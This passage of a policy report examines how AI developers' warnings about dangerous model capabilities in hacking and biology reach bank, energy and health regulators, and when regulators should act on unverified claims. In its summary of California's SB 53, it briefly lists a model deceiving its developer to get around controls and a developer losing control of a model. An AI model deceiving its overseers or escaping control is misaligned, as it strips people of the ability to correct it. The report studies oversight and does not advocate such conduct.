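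A biological claim is also much harder to test. AISI could let Mythos Preview attack a practice network, but nobody can responsibly let a novice try to make a weapon with a chatbot's help. Testers instead use stand-ins, such as difficult biology questions. According to Transformer, ChatGPT agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one such test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. The improvement is large, but the test is very small, and answering questions is different from laboratory work, where practical skill matters a great deal.

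Stand-in tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. OpenAI warns that a model with web access may score too high because it looked up an answer instead of reasoning its way to it. OpenAI also treats its scores as a lower bound, because someone who prompted or trained the model differently might get better results. A health official therefore can't assume that the true danger is either smaller or larger than the company fears.

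Authority over biology is also split among agencies. In the United States, the FDA approves vaccines and drugs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks and, with the Department of Agriculture, inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) can set conditions on research it pays for. The government's March 2012 policy on risky biological research covered only federally funded work, and a rule like that would not cover a private company's AI model. A developer that wanted to warn a health regulator about a biological risk would have to choose among several, and each could reasonably assume that another was handling the warning.

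The H5N1 board recommended that researchers and their funders identify dangerous work early, before a paper was ready to publish. An AI developer could similarly tell health regulators when its tests first show a worrying change, which would give officials weeks to find the right experts before the launch.

### The response to the 2026 cyber warnings

Health regulators had more obvious things to do about Mythos because they already had powers over device security. Yet neither the FDA nor its parent department appears to have published anything in 2026 specifically about frontier models' hacking abilities. Health-ISAC issued most of the public warnings. Hospitals and device makers seem to have received nothing comparable to the guidance that New York's financial regulator sent its firms in May.

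The FDA had updated its general advice shortly before. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February to replace a June 2025 version, recommends how manufacturers should design secure devices and what they should submit when they ask to sell one. Some of the duties behind these recommendations are law. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-capable devices to have a plan for handling vulnerabilities, to release patches both on a regular schedule and urgently for critical flaws, and to give the FDA a list of each device's software components.

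The component list could be particularly useful now that AI tools find so many flaws in shared software. When someone reports a flaw in a common code library, a maker with an accurate list can quickly tell hospitals whether its infusion pump contains that library. Without the list, its engineers would have to search the product first.

Section 524B applies only to applications submitted since March 2023, and hospitals often keep equipment for ten years or more. The FDA can still inspect the makers of older devices, warn the public and seek recalls, though getting a dangerous product out of use is slow and expensive. In 2019 it warned about Medtronic insulin pumps whose settings an attacker could change. No update could fix the problem, so the company recalled 11 models, and the FDA told patients how to protect themselves until their replacements arrived.

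The FDA has a good precedent for a warning that names no product. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviewed the 18 cybersecurity notices that the agency issued from June 2013 to January 2025 and found no reported injuries or deaths from the flaws. Most concerned particular devices or software components, but the 2013 notice was about networked medical equipment in general. It advised manufacturers to avoid built-in passwords and deliver patches promptly, and advised hospitals to limit access to their networks. The FDA could have published an updated version within days of the Mythos announcement without vouching for Anthropic's claims.

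The FDA could also review its old decisions. In 2017 the government judged that only a highly skilled attacker could exploit the St. Jude flaws. Such attackers were rare, which made it easier to justify letting each patient choose whether to get the pacemaker update. That reasoning is weaker if an AI model can supply the skill. The pacemakers are probably not the most urgent case, because an attacker still has to get near the patient and many of the devices will have reached the end of their lives. Patient monitors and pumps on a hospital network can be attacked from farther away. The FDA could ask the makers named in its 18 notices how many affected devices hospitals still use without the fix, and start with those an intruder could reach from outside the building.

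## Where a capability disclosure goes in December 2026

In December 2026, no American or European law clearly requires AI developers to tell bank, energy or health regulators that an unreleased model can do something dangerous. Developers do report to governments, but through channels that officials built for other purposes, and most reports go to emergency, security or AI offices.

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Secrecy | Does a sector regulator see it? |
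|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to | A model that may be unusually good at hacking | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA | Classified test, nondisclosure terms, unpublished rules | No duty to tell one, though the Treasury takes part |
| Gold Eagle | Anyone | A specific software flaw | The Treasury and CISA | Secret until a patch is ready or a deadline passes | No duty to tell one; an ISAC may tell the sector's firms |
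| CAISI testing agreements | Developers that signed one | The model itself, for testing | The Commerce Department | Unpublished agreements | No known duty to tell one |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Serious incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests | The office may forward incident reports but need not |
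| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers | Serious incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State records law, which protects trade secrets | The office sits inside a financial regulator |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | A report on each model, and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Official confidentiality | National authorities hear of incidents "as appropriate" |

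The framework, the CAISI agreements and the EU rules all allow disclosures about what a model can do. Gold Eagle takes reports of flaws, and the state laws mostly cover incidents.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order treats software flaws and AI models separately.

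The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for flaws with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the findings and help distribute patches. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the clearinghouse's members as the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director, the secretaries of defense and homeland security, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. Bank supervisors have a link to this group because the OCC is part of the Treasury, but energy and health regulators have none.

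For models, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework around it. A developer that suspects its new model is unusually good at hacking can ask the government to assess it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and the two sides choose those partners together.

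A May draft allowed a head start of up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If the framework had existed in the spring and Anthropic had given the government the full period, officials would have had Mythos Preview from March 8. A bank supervisor told that day would have had a month before the Treasury meeting to ask banks about their oldest systems.

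The order doesn't guarantee that the supervisor would hear about a disclosure. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organizations that should get better security tools, but it doesn't mention their regulators. It doesn't mention the Department of Energy or the Department of Health and Human Services either. The closest provision is an instruction to work "in coordination with other agencies, as appropriate", which allows the three lead agencies to consult FERC or the FDA but doesn't require them to.

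The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a developer that found its model could help someone make a dangerous virus would get no help from this process. The process is optional, and the order's section on models explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, so developers know that the government has other ways to stop a release.

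### A finished framework that nobody has published

The 60 days ran out on August 1. The White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported two days later in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On August 4 officials reviewed the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, calls that text the current draft and reports that attendees suggested a further event, so the framework may not have been quite finished. The administration still hadn't released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and does not appear to have done so since.

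Outsiders therefore know little beyond what the order outlines. They don't know which officials can see a test result, how long the confidentiality terms last, how the government and the developer pick partners, or what happens if a developer releases a covered model without waiting.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. But the case for some secrecy is fairly good. If the test questions leaked, a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score would mean much less. A published threshold would also show foreign governments which skills the NSA considers dangerous.

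But these reasons apply to the test and hardly at all to the procedure around it. A published list of the offices that receive a result would not help an attacker. The missing details also matter more to a sector regulator than to almost anyone else. The order allows access on condition of "nondisclosure requirements", which could easily forbid an NSA employee to tell a FERC official what the model did. FERC cannot tell from the public record whether they do. The companies at the August 4 meeting may know, even though some agencies do not.

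### How a report gets into Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened on July 14, twelve days late. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

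Anyone can report a flaw through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which researchers and software makers have used since 2020 to coordinate disclosure. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle's software removes duplicates and helps staff check whether flaws are real, and reports that qualify become cases in VINCE. Coordinated disclosure then proceeds as usual.

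The people who check the reports have probably changed since the launch. CERT/CC ran VINCE with CISA's sponsorship, and the software was originally meant to rank reports and deliver them to CERT/CC. On September 17, CISA replaced VINCE with a version that it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). The new version is supposed to have a clearer form and automate more of the publication of advisories. It is unclear how much of the checking CERT/CC still does.

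In August, Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who had reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a program this size and that reports could wait weeks or months. Moving the system to CISA, which was also short of staff, doesn't obviously fix that.

Useful information from Gold Eagle can reach an industry without going through its regulator. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* tells water companies that their threat-sharing center takes part and will pass on any information they can act on, and that members can apply to join directly. This makes sense for patches, since the water companies have to install them. But a regulator that isn't included can't tell which companies received the information, much as FERC couldn't in 2007.

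Gold Eagle has no obvious place for a capability claim. If a developer's model found 500 flaws in a week, the developer could submit all 500, but the system would record only the flawed products, not the change in the model. An analyst might infer that change from the volume of reports. With a little effort, the clearinghouse could make this a routine signal by counting the confirmed flaws that arrive each week for each kind of software. If reports on hospital software tripled in a month, a health regulator who saw the counts would have good reason to ask questions, even if no developer had contacted the regulator.

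### Results and trust

*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced in July that the program had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. The government does not appear to have published any since. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the program had helped. The number of reports received, the share that were real and the median days from report to patch would be enough to begin with, and none of these would reveal an unpatched flaw.

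Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that specialists were divided a month after the clearinghouse launched. Alex Stamos, who organized the open letter against the June export order, saw no need for the program and wanted the government to restaff CISA instead. Moussouris thought it could be valuable if it checked findings before they reached volunteer maintainers, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. She doubted that it could coordinate the scanning, because researchers around the world will keep choosing what to scan.

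The Treasury's leading role worried several of them. The Treasury knows the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos, but Moussouris pointed out that researchers and software makers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with CISA, and have neither with the Treasury. A utility or a hospital supplier has even less reason to think of sending confidential information to the Treasury.

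A single store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target. Moussouris compared breaching one to hitting "the bug jackpot" without having to break into a thousand separate projects. Spreading the same secrets over a thousand volunteer projects isn't very safe either. It is better to keep each report for as short a time as possible, which depends on having enough analysts.

Private programs compete with Gold Eagle for the same reports. The Linux Foundation started one called Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard started another called Athena, with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expected that people would go to the government first only with a flaw that needed national coordination, not with an ordinary one. Lorenc has an interest in that view because he runs a rival program. Two months later his company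 broke the PHP embargo, so the private programs have trust problems too. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that Anthropic had promised to take part in Gold Eagle but that the administration had not named the participating companies. Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, which in early December was again close to expiring.

### Testing by the Commerce Department

The oldest American channel for a capability disclosure is a set of voluntary agreements with CAISI. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025 and made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing.

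These agreements suit a capability claim better than any of the American laws do, because the government can test the model itself. A finding from CAISI that a model can break into a hospital-sized network would be much more useful to a health regulator than the same claim from the developer. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month.

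CAISI's partners inside the government are mostly security agencies and laboratories. A task force the institute set up in November 2024 included experts from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, which have scientists who can design a test. None of the experts came from FERC, the FDA or a bank supervisor. The agreements are not public, so those regulators can't check whether CAISI is allowed to show them a result.

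Executive Order 14409 could leave a developer unsure whether to call CAISI or the NSA first. The NSA now decides which models count as covered, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, which BGR notes was missing from the May draft. A developer with a biological finding would have to call CAISI, since the order's test covers only hacking.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

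The law's list of critical safety incidents is short:

- someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

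A capability jump is none of these. Even the summer's accidental break-ins probably didn't qualify, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempts to conceal anything in its four cases.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Companies use unreleased models internally, so a dangerous new ability might well appear in a summary, though on the default schedule this could be nearly three months after the company noticed it.

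The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what a bank regulator worries about. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model's help counts if it results in a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a break-in at a payments company, the attack seems to fall outside both categories.

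California's emergency office may, but doesn't have to, pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after weighing the danger to trade secrets and security. The state's bank regulator or health department could therefore hear of an incident within a day or not at all. The law also protects employees who work on safety from being fired for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, so a safety engineer might have clearer legal protection for calling the OCC than the company has.

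New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, making this the only one of these laws that places the recipient inside a sector regulator. AI specialists there could easily consult bank examiners. But the reporting requirement still depends on an incident, and other departments regulate New York's hospitals and utilities.

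Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could be more useful to sector regulators than incident reports, because an auditor examines a company before anything has gone wrong. Yearly audits are far too infrequent to alert regulators to a new capability, but they could show whether a developer's tests are good enough to believe when it reports one.

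### The European rules

The EU comes closest to requiring capability disclosures. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the condition. The notice is still more about the amount of computation used in training than about any particular ability.

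The details are in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the act. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the market. The report covers what the model can do and how the company assessed the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

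The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The summer's break-ins might have counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, depending on where the companies were.

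The weak point in the European rules is the phrase "on the market". A developer that thinks its model is too dangerous to sell may give it only to a few partners in the United States, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. It then probably does not have to send the AI Office a model report, although a leak would also endanger European banks. More alarming models are therefore more likely to stay outside the European rules for their first months.

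Incident reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Under the AI Act, financial supervisors oversee the high-risk AI systems that banks use in their financial services, such as credit scoring. That role gives the ECB no right to see a model report, and neither the act nor the code requires the AI Office to send the ECB one.

### What Congress and the White House have proposed

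Three proposals before Congress in early December would each create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

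Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would change capability disclosure the most, because an evaluator working in the developer's building could notice a jump without waiting for the company to report it. Schiff's approval requirement would also give the government a reliable point at which to learn about a model, but a company could use the model internally for months before seeking approval. Under all three, bank, energy and health regulators would depend on Commerce choosing to share what it learned, unless Congress requires it to in the final text. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's reports would continue alongside the federal ones.

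The administration prefers to rely on promises from AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September after a meeting with Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls, including monitoring of what models can do. Companies that monitor their models well will at least know when they have something to disclose. But nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their 2023 promises to share such information, and the new "morally binding" commitment has much the same defect.

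### One recipient or several

Suppose a developer discovers in December that its unreleased model can get from a hospital's office network into its patient monitors. No one has used this ability in an attack, so the state incident rules don't apply. Gold Eagle will take any specific flaws in the monitors, and CISA can contact their maker. The developer may ask the NSA to test the model, let CAISI try it, or mention the finding in its next summary to California. The FDA could ask every maker of patient monitors what it plans to do, but it learns of the finding only if one of these offices tells it. Banks must tell their regulator about a break-in within 36 hours, but the developer has no deadline for telling the hospitals' regulator what its model can do.

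Sending disclosures to a single central recipient has several advantages. The NSA, CAISI and Britain's AISI can test a model, unlike the FDA and FERC. Fewer people would know the secret. A developer that notified the responsible American regulators itself would have to contact at least the OCC, the Fed, the FDIC, the SEC, FERC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FDA and the CDC, in addition to any state or foreign authorities. It would probably miss one, and the agencies might reach different conclusions. The central route is also legally safer, since the 2015 act probably doesn't protect an AI company that shares a threat with a bank regulator.

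The argument for telling sector regulators directly is that central offices know too little about the industries and tend to keep what they receive. Intel's mistake about control systems in 2017 and Commerce's treatment of vetted defenders in June are examples of the first problem. As for the second, the NSA classifies much of its work, and a warning that only people with security clearances can read will be of little use to a state utility commission.

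These arguments could be reconciled if the developer reported to one office and that office had a duty to forward a short summary within a fixed time. American law already has a similar arrangement for cyber incidents. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, CISA must make the reports it receives from infrastructure firms available within 24 hours to the federal agency responsible for the sector, which is the Treasury for finance, the Department of Energy for energy and Health and Human Services for health. Those reports come from victims, but extending the duty to warnings from AI developers would be a modest change. The extension would have to name the regulators too, since FERC is independent of the Department of Energy.

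The summary could leave out anything that would help an attacker or a competitor. It would mainly need to name the kind of system at risk and anyone who has tested the model or has access to it. The summary would need to go to only one or two named people in each agency.

Some of this could happen without Congress. A developer that reports to CAISI or the NSA can attach an unclassified page and agree in writing to its onward use, which removes the most likely excuse for not sharing it. The order's phrase about other agencies also leaves room for FERC and the FDA to ask the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to add them to the distribution list.

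## How far to act before a claim is verified

Even a regulator that receives its one-page summary on time has to decide what to ask of its firms before anyone outside the developer has confirmed the claim. Weather forecasters have worked on such decisions since the 1950s. A road crew that hears of a possible frost can salt the roads, which costs money, or leave them alone and risk accidents. The usual rule is to act when p exceeds C/L. For a capability disclosure, p is the chance that the claim is true in the way that matters, C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss that acting would prevent if the claim is true.

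The rule comes from comparing the average outcomes of acting and not acting. A regulator that acts incurs C whether or not the claim is true but avoids L only if it is true, so acting is worth p × L − C on average. This is positive whenever p is above C/L.

The condition "in the way that matters" can make p much lower than the chance that the developer's report is accurate. A model may be able to write exploits without any bank losing money, if the banks fix their weaknesses before attackers get something comparable. Suppose an official estimates a 90 percent chance that the model can do what the developer reports, a 60 percent chance that attackers get a similar one within a year, and a 50 percent chance that they then find the supervised firms still exposed. These numbers are invented, but multiplying them gives 27 percent, and an official who has just watched a convincing demonstration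 could easily use 90 percent for p instead. The 50 percent estimate also has to allow for defenders who use the same models. *When machines attack* (Yong 2026), a paper for the BIS, lists faster discovery of flaws and faster response to incidents among the benefits.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator is considering two measures, each of which would prevent a separate loss of $50 million if the claim is true (all figures here are invented). Asking every bank to check its backups costs $1 million, so it is worth doing if p, the probability that the claim is true, is above 1/50, or 2 percent. Ordering every bank to install all critical updates within a day costs $30 million, mostly because some updates will break things, so it is worth doing only if p is above 60 percent. If p is 50 percent, the backup check has an expected net benefit of $24 million, and the patching order has an expected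 net loss of $5 million.

In practice, the measures prevent some of the same losses. If good backups mean that fast patching would prevent damage of 40 instead of 50, p must reach 75 percent instead of 60 to justify the order. A regulator should therefore take the cheap measures first and then work out how much more damage the expensive ones would prevent.

A test can justify the expensive measure. Suppose an outside laboratory can run one that confirms 90 percent of true claims and wrongly confirms 20 percent of false ones. Out of 100 claims with a p of 50 percent, the test confirms 45 true claims and 10 false ones, so a confirmed claim is true 45 times in 55, or about 82 percent of the time. Of the 45 claims it does not confirm, five are true, or about 11 percent. The regulator would issue the order after a positive result and hold back after a negative one.

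Some of the damage may happen during testing. If a tenth of the avoidable loss occurs before the test is finished, an order can prevent only 45. Over the 100 claims, the regulator then saves 45 × 45 = 2,025 and spends 55 × 30 = 1,650, a gain of 375, or 3.75 per claim. Testing first is the best choice, because acting at once is worth −5 per claim and never acting is worth 0. The regulator should pay at most 3.75 per claim for the test.

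Waiting for a test is no longer worthwhile once the delay forfeits about 27 percent of the avoidable loss. AISI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months gives a rough time limit. If the avoidable loss shrinks evenly over that period, 27 percent of it can no longer be avoided after 32 to 57 days, so a test should take about a month at most. In April, a regulator considering an expensive order could have waited a week for AISI's first results and lost very little.

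With the same numbers, testing first beats the alternatives only when p is between about 31 and 79 percent. Below that range, even a positive result leaves too much doubt to justify the order, and above it, the delay causes a larger loss than the test can prevent.

A failure on a real test of hacking ability is also weaker evidence than a failure on this one. Suppose a real test confirms 60 percent of true claims and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false ones. A positive result then raises p from 50 to about 92 percent, and a negative one lowers it only to about 30 percent. This test is worth the same 3.75, because it leads to fewer wasted orders on false claims. But 30 percent is far above the 2 percent needed to justify the backup check, so a failed test is no reason to cancel the cheap measures.

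### Who decides, who is told and when it ends

The arithmetic supports acting in stages. The time limits in the table below are suggestions. If attacks have already started, a regulator should skip to the last row.

| Stage | What firms are asked to do | Evidence needed | Who decides | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two days | Check backups, list the systems outsiders can reach, name a contact | A credible claim | The official in charge of technology risk | 90 days |
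| First month | Patch exposed systems first, with shorter testing where the firm can undo the change | Some outside support, such as confirmed flaws | The head of supervision | 60 days |
| After a check | Meet binding deadlines or disconnect certain systems | An independent test or confirmed attacks | The head of the agency or its board | 30 days |

To be credible, a claim should come in writing from someone with access to the model. It should also be specific enough that it could be proved wrong, such as "our model took over a practice network in three of ten attempts" rather than "our model is dangerous."

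For each measure, the regulator should write down its reasons, which could fit on one page. This record should include who made each allegation, who has tested it, the estimates of p, C and L, and what would change the decision. To renew a measure when it expires, the regulator has to give new reasons. Commerce's June order against Anthropic had neither an expiry date nor public reasons.

The same person should not supply all three numbers, because an official who sets them all can make the rule produce any answer. A testing body such as CAISI or AISI can judge the model's ability, and the sector regulator can judge its firms' exposure. Engineers at a few firms, including at least one small one, should estimate the cost, since they know what breaks when they patch in a hurry.

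Every supervised firm should get the regulator's advice on the same day, but not the disclosure behind it. A meeting of the kind that Shah, writing in Notice & Comment, wants to formalize may help with the largest firms, but the first stage doesn't need one. Regulators of other sectors should get the advice too. The developer should see a draft so that it can correct mistakes, but it should not be able to block publication. When a measure ends, the regulator should tell firms whether the claim held up, since they will remember this the next time.

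### When p is only a guess

Nobody can say whether p, the chance of a serious attack, is 40 percent or 55 percent, and experts may disagree about it as much as the H5N1 board did, but this matters less than it seems to. The decision on the backup check is the same for any p from 3 to 100 percent. Near the threshold for an expensive measure, a wrong guess can change the decision, but taking the measure and not taking it have almost the same expected value there. If the true p is 65 percent and the regulator guesses 55 and does not issue the order, the mistake raises the expected loss by 2.5, a twentieth of the loss at stake.

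A bad estimate of L, the avoidable loss, can do more harm. If L is 100 instead of 50, the patching order is worthwhile when the claim is at least 30 percent likely to be true. If L is 35, the threshold is 86 percent. Regulators can narrow the estimate before the next disclosure, without secret information, by asking firms what a day's outage of each important service would cost.

Developers could also take advantage of a low threshold. If any credible claim leads a regulator to write to every bank, a company could get free publicity by making one. The first-stage measures should therefore never include buying or testing the developer's product. Before discussing a claim, several people should separately write down how likely they think it is to be true, and the agency should keep their estimates. After a few years, it would know whether claims rated 50 percent likely turned out to be true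 about half the time.

### Warnings that tire their audience

A regulator that acts on any claim with at least a 2 percent chance of being true will act on many false ones. If every claim had exactly a 2 percent chance, 49 out of 50 would be false on average. Each false alarm may make firms slower to respond to the next warning, and the basic rule doesn't account for this.

Suppose, again with an invented number, that each false alarm causes a further loss of 2.5 because firms ignore later warnings. The regulator should then act when p is above (C + 2.5)/(L + 2.5). This raises the threshold from 2 percent to about 7 percent for the backup check, but only from 60 to 62 percent for the patching order. Warning fatigue is mainly a reason to be careful with frequent warnings that take little effort to act on, which officials are most tempted to send because each one seems harmless.

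Studies differ on how much harm false alarms do. A 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people where local forecasters had issued more false alarms. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents about two hurricanes in 1996 and found that a false alarm for one had little effect on whether people left for the other. Residents could follow the hurricanes on television for days and judge the danger for themselves. Firms that hear about an unreleased AI model can't do that, so the tornado result is the more worrying comparison, though companies with security teams may well behave differently from households.

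In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested whether false alarms make people less likely to follow advice. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how closely people followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both. A regulator could likewise tell firms that it thinks a claim has, say, a one in three chance of mattering to them, instead of calling it "serious".

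In March 2002, the United States introduced a terrorism alert scale with five colors, from green for low risk to red for severe. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle color, so yellow soon conveyed nothing new. The level for air travel stayed at orange for more than four years, from August 2006 until the system ended in April 2011. A bank or shopping mall could not tell from the color alone what to look for or when to stop.

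The alerts changed the behavior of people who had instructions for responding to them. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found that crime in Washington fell by about 7 percent on high-alert days, which they attributed to extra police on the streets. Most firms and citizens had no comparable plan. Jacob Shapiro and Dara Kay Cohen argued in 2007 that the government was asking others to take expensive precautions without giving them reasons to believe the precautions were necessary. An alert in August 2004 was more specific. It covered financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, and officials named several buildings. Much of the intelligence soon turned out to be several years old, but the alert lasted until November.

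In 2011 Homeland Security replaced its color-coded threat levels with alerts that describe a particular threat and carry an end date. Janet Napolitano, then the secretary, said the colors had often given "little practical information". But in 2015 the department added a bulletin for more general dangers, and it repeatedly renewed the bulletins in the following years. Putting an end date on a warning helps only if officials need a new reason to extend it.

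Repeated warnings about AI and hacking could easily lose their effect. In the spring, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency, warned of a wave of patches. On November 3 it warned of an "unprecedented rise" in attacks, on November 24 it reported on AI-driven attacks, and in early December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Each may have been justified, but a hospital security manager who reads them all still needs to know what to do this week that was unnecessary last month.

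### Losses that are shared or catastrophic

A bank that applies the rule to itself will often do less than the system needs. Suppose a break-in would cost the bank 10 and its customers and other banks 40. If patching costs the bank 30, it isn't worthwhile for the bank even if a break-in is certain. When everyone's losses are counted, patching is worthwhile if the probability of a break-in is above 60 percent. Advice won't solve this, because ignoring the advice makes sense for the bank's shareholders. When a measure is worthwhile only because it prevents damage to others, the regulator needs to require it or share the cost.

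The cost (C) of a sector-wide order is also more than the sum of what each bank would estimate for itself. If a hundred banks install the same faulty update on the same night, their systems will fail together, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

Very large losses cause a different problem. If L is 50,000 instead of 50, the measure that costs 30 is justified once p exceeds 0.06 percent, and almost any story about a catastrophe meets that threshold. Nobody can tell a 0.01 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, so people using the rule end up approving measures against whatever they fear most. This is a weakness of the rule, particularly for biological claims.

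Two habits make it easier to decide how far to act before a claim is verified. The first is to count only the harm a measure would prevent. Asking laboratories to report unusual infections faster might prevent a small share of the deaths in an engineered epidemic, and withdrawing one company's model might prevent almost none if other models can do the same. The second is to prefer measures that have other benefits. Tested backups, manual controls at power stations and disease surveillance all help against ordinary accidents, so a regulator can justify them without settling how likely the worst case is.

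Ignoring catastrophic losses because they are hard to estimate would be the worse mistake. People buy fire insurance even though it costs more than they get back on average, because they could not recover from losing the house. For the same reason, a regulator can spend somewhat more than C/L suggests to prevent a failure that would stop a country's payments.

### Firms that wait for orders

If regulators announce that expensive measures can wait until a claim is verified, some firms will take that as permission to do nothing in the meantime. The utilities' slow response to the Aurora advisory is a good reason to worry about this. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports that security experts blamed slow decisions inside Japanese organizations for the spread of damage from attacks.

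The staged approach works only if the regulator makes clear that its requests are a minimum. A large bank that can test an update in two hours has a lower C than the sector average, so it should act earlier than the sector as a whole. In its first request, the regulator could ask each firm to write down which event would make it disconnect a given system, and who has the authority to do so outside working hours. This takes little effort, and a firm that has done it is less likely to wait for a letter from the regulator before acting.

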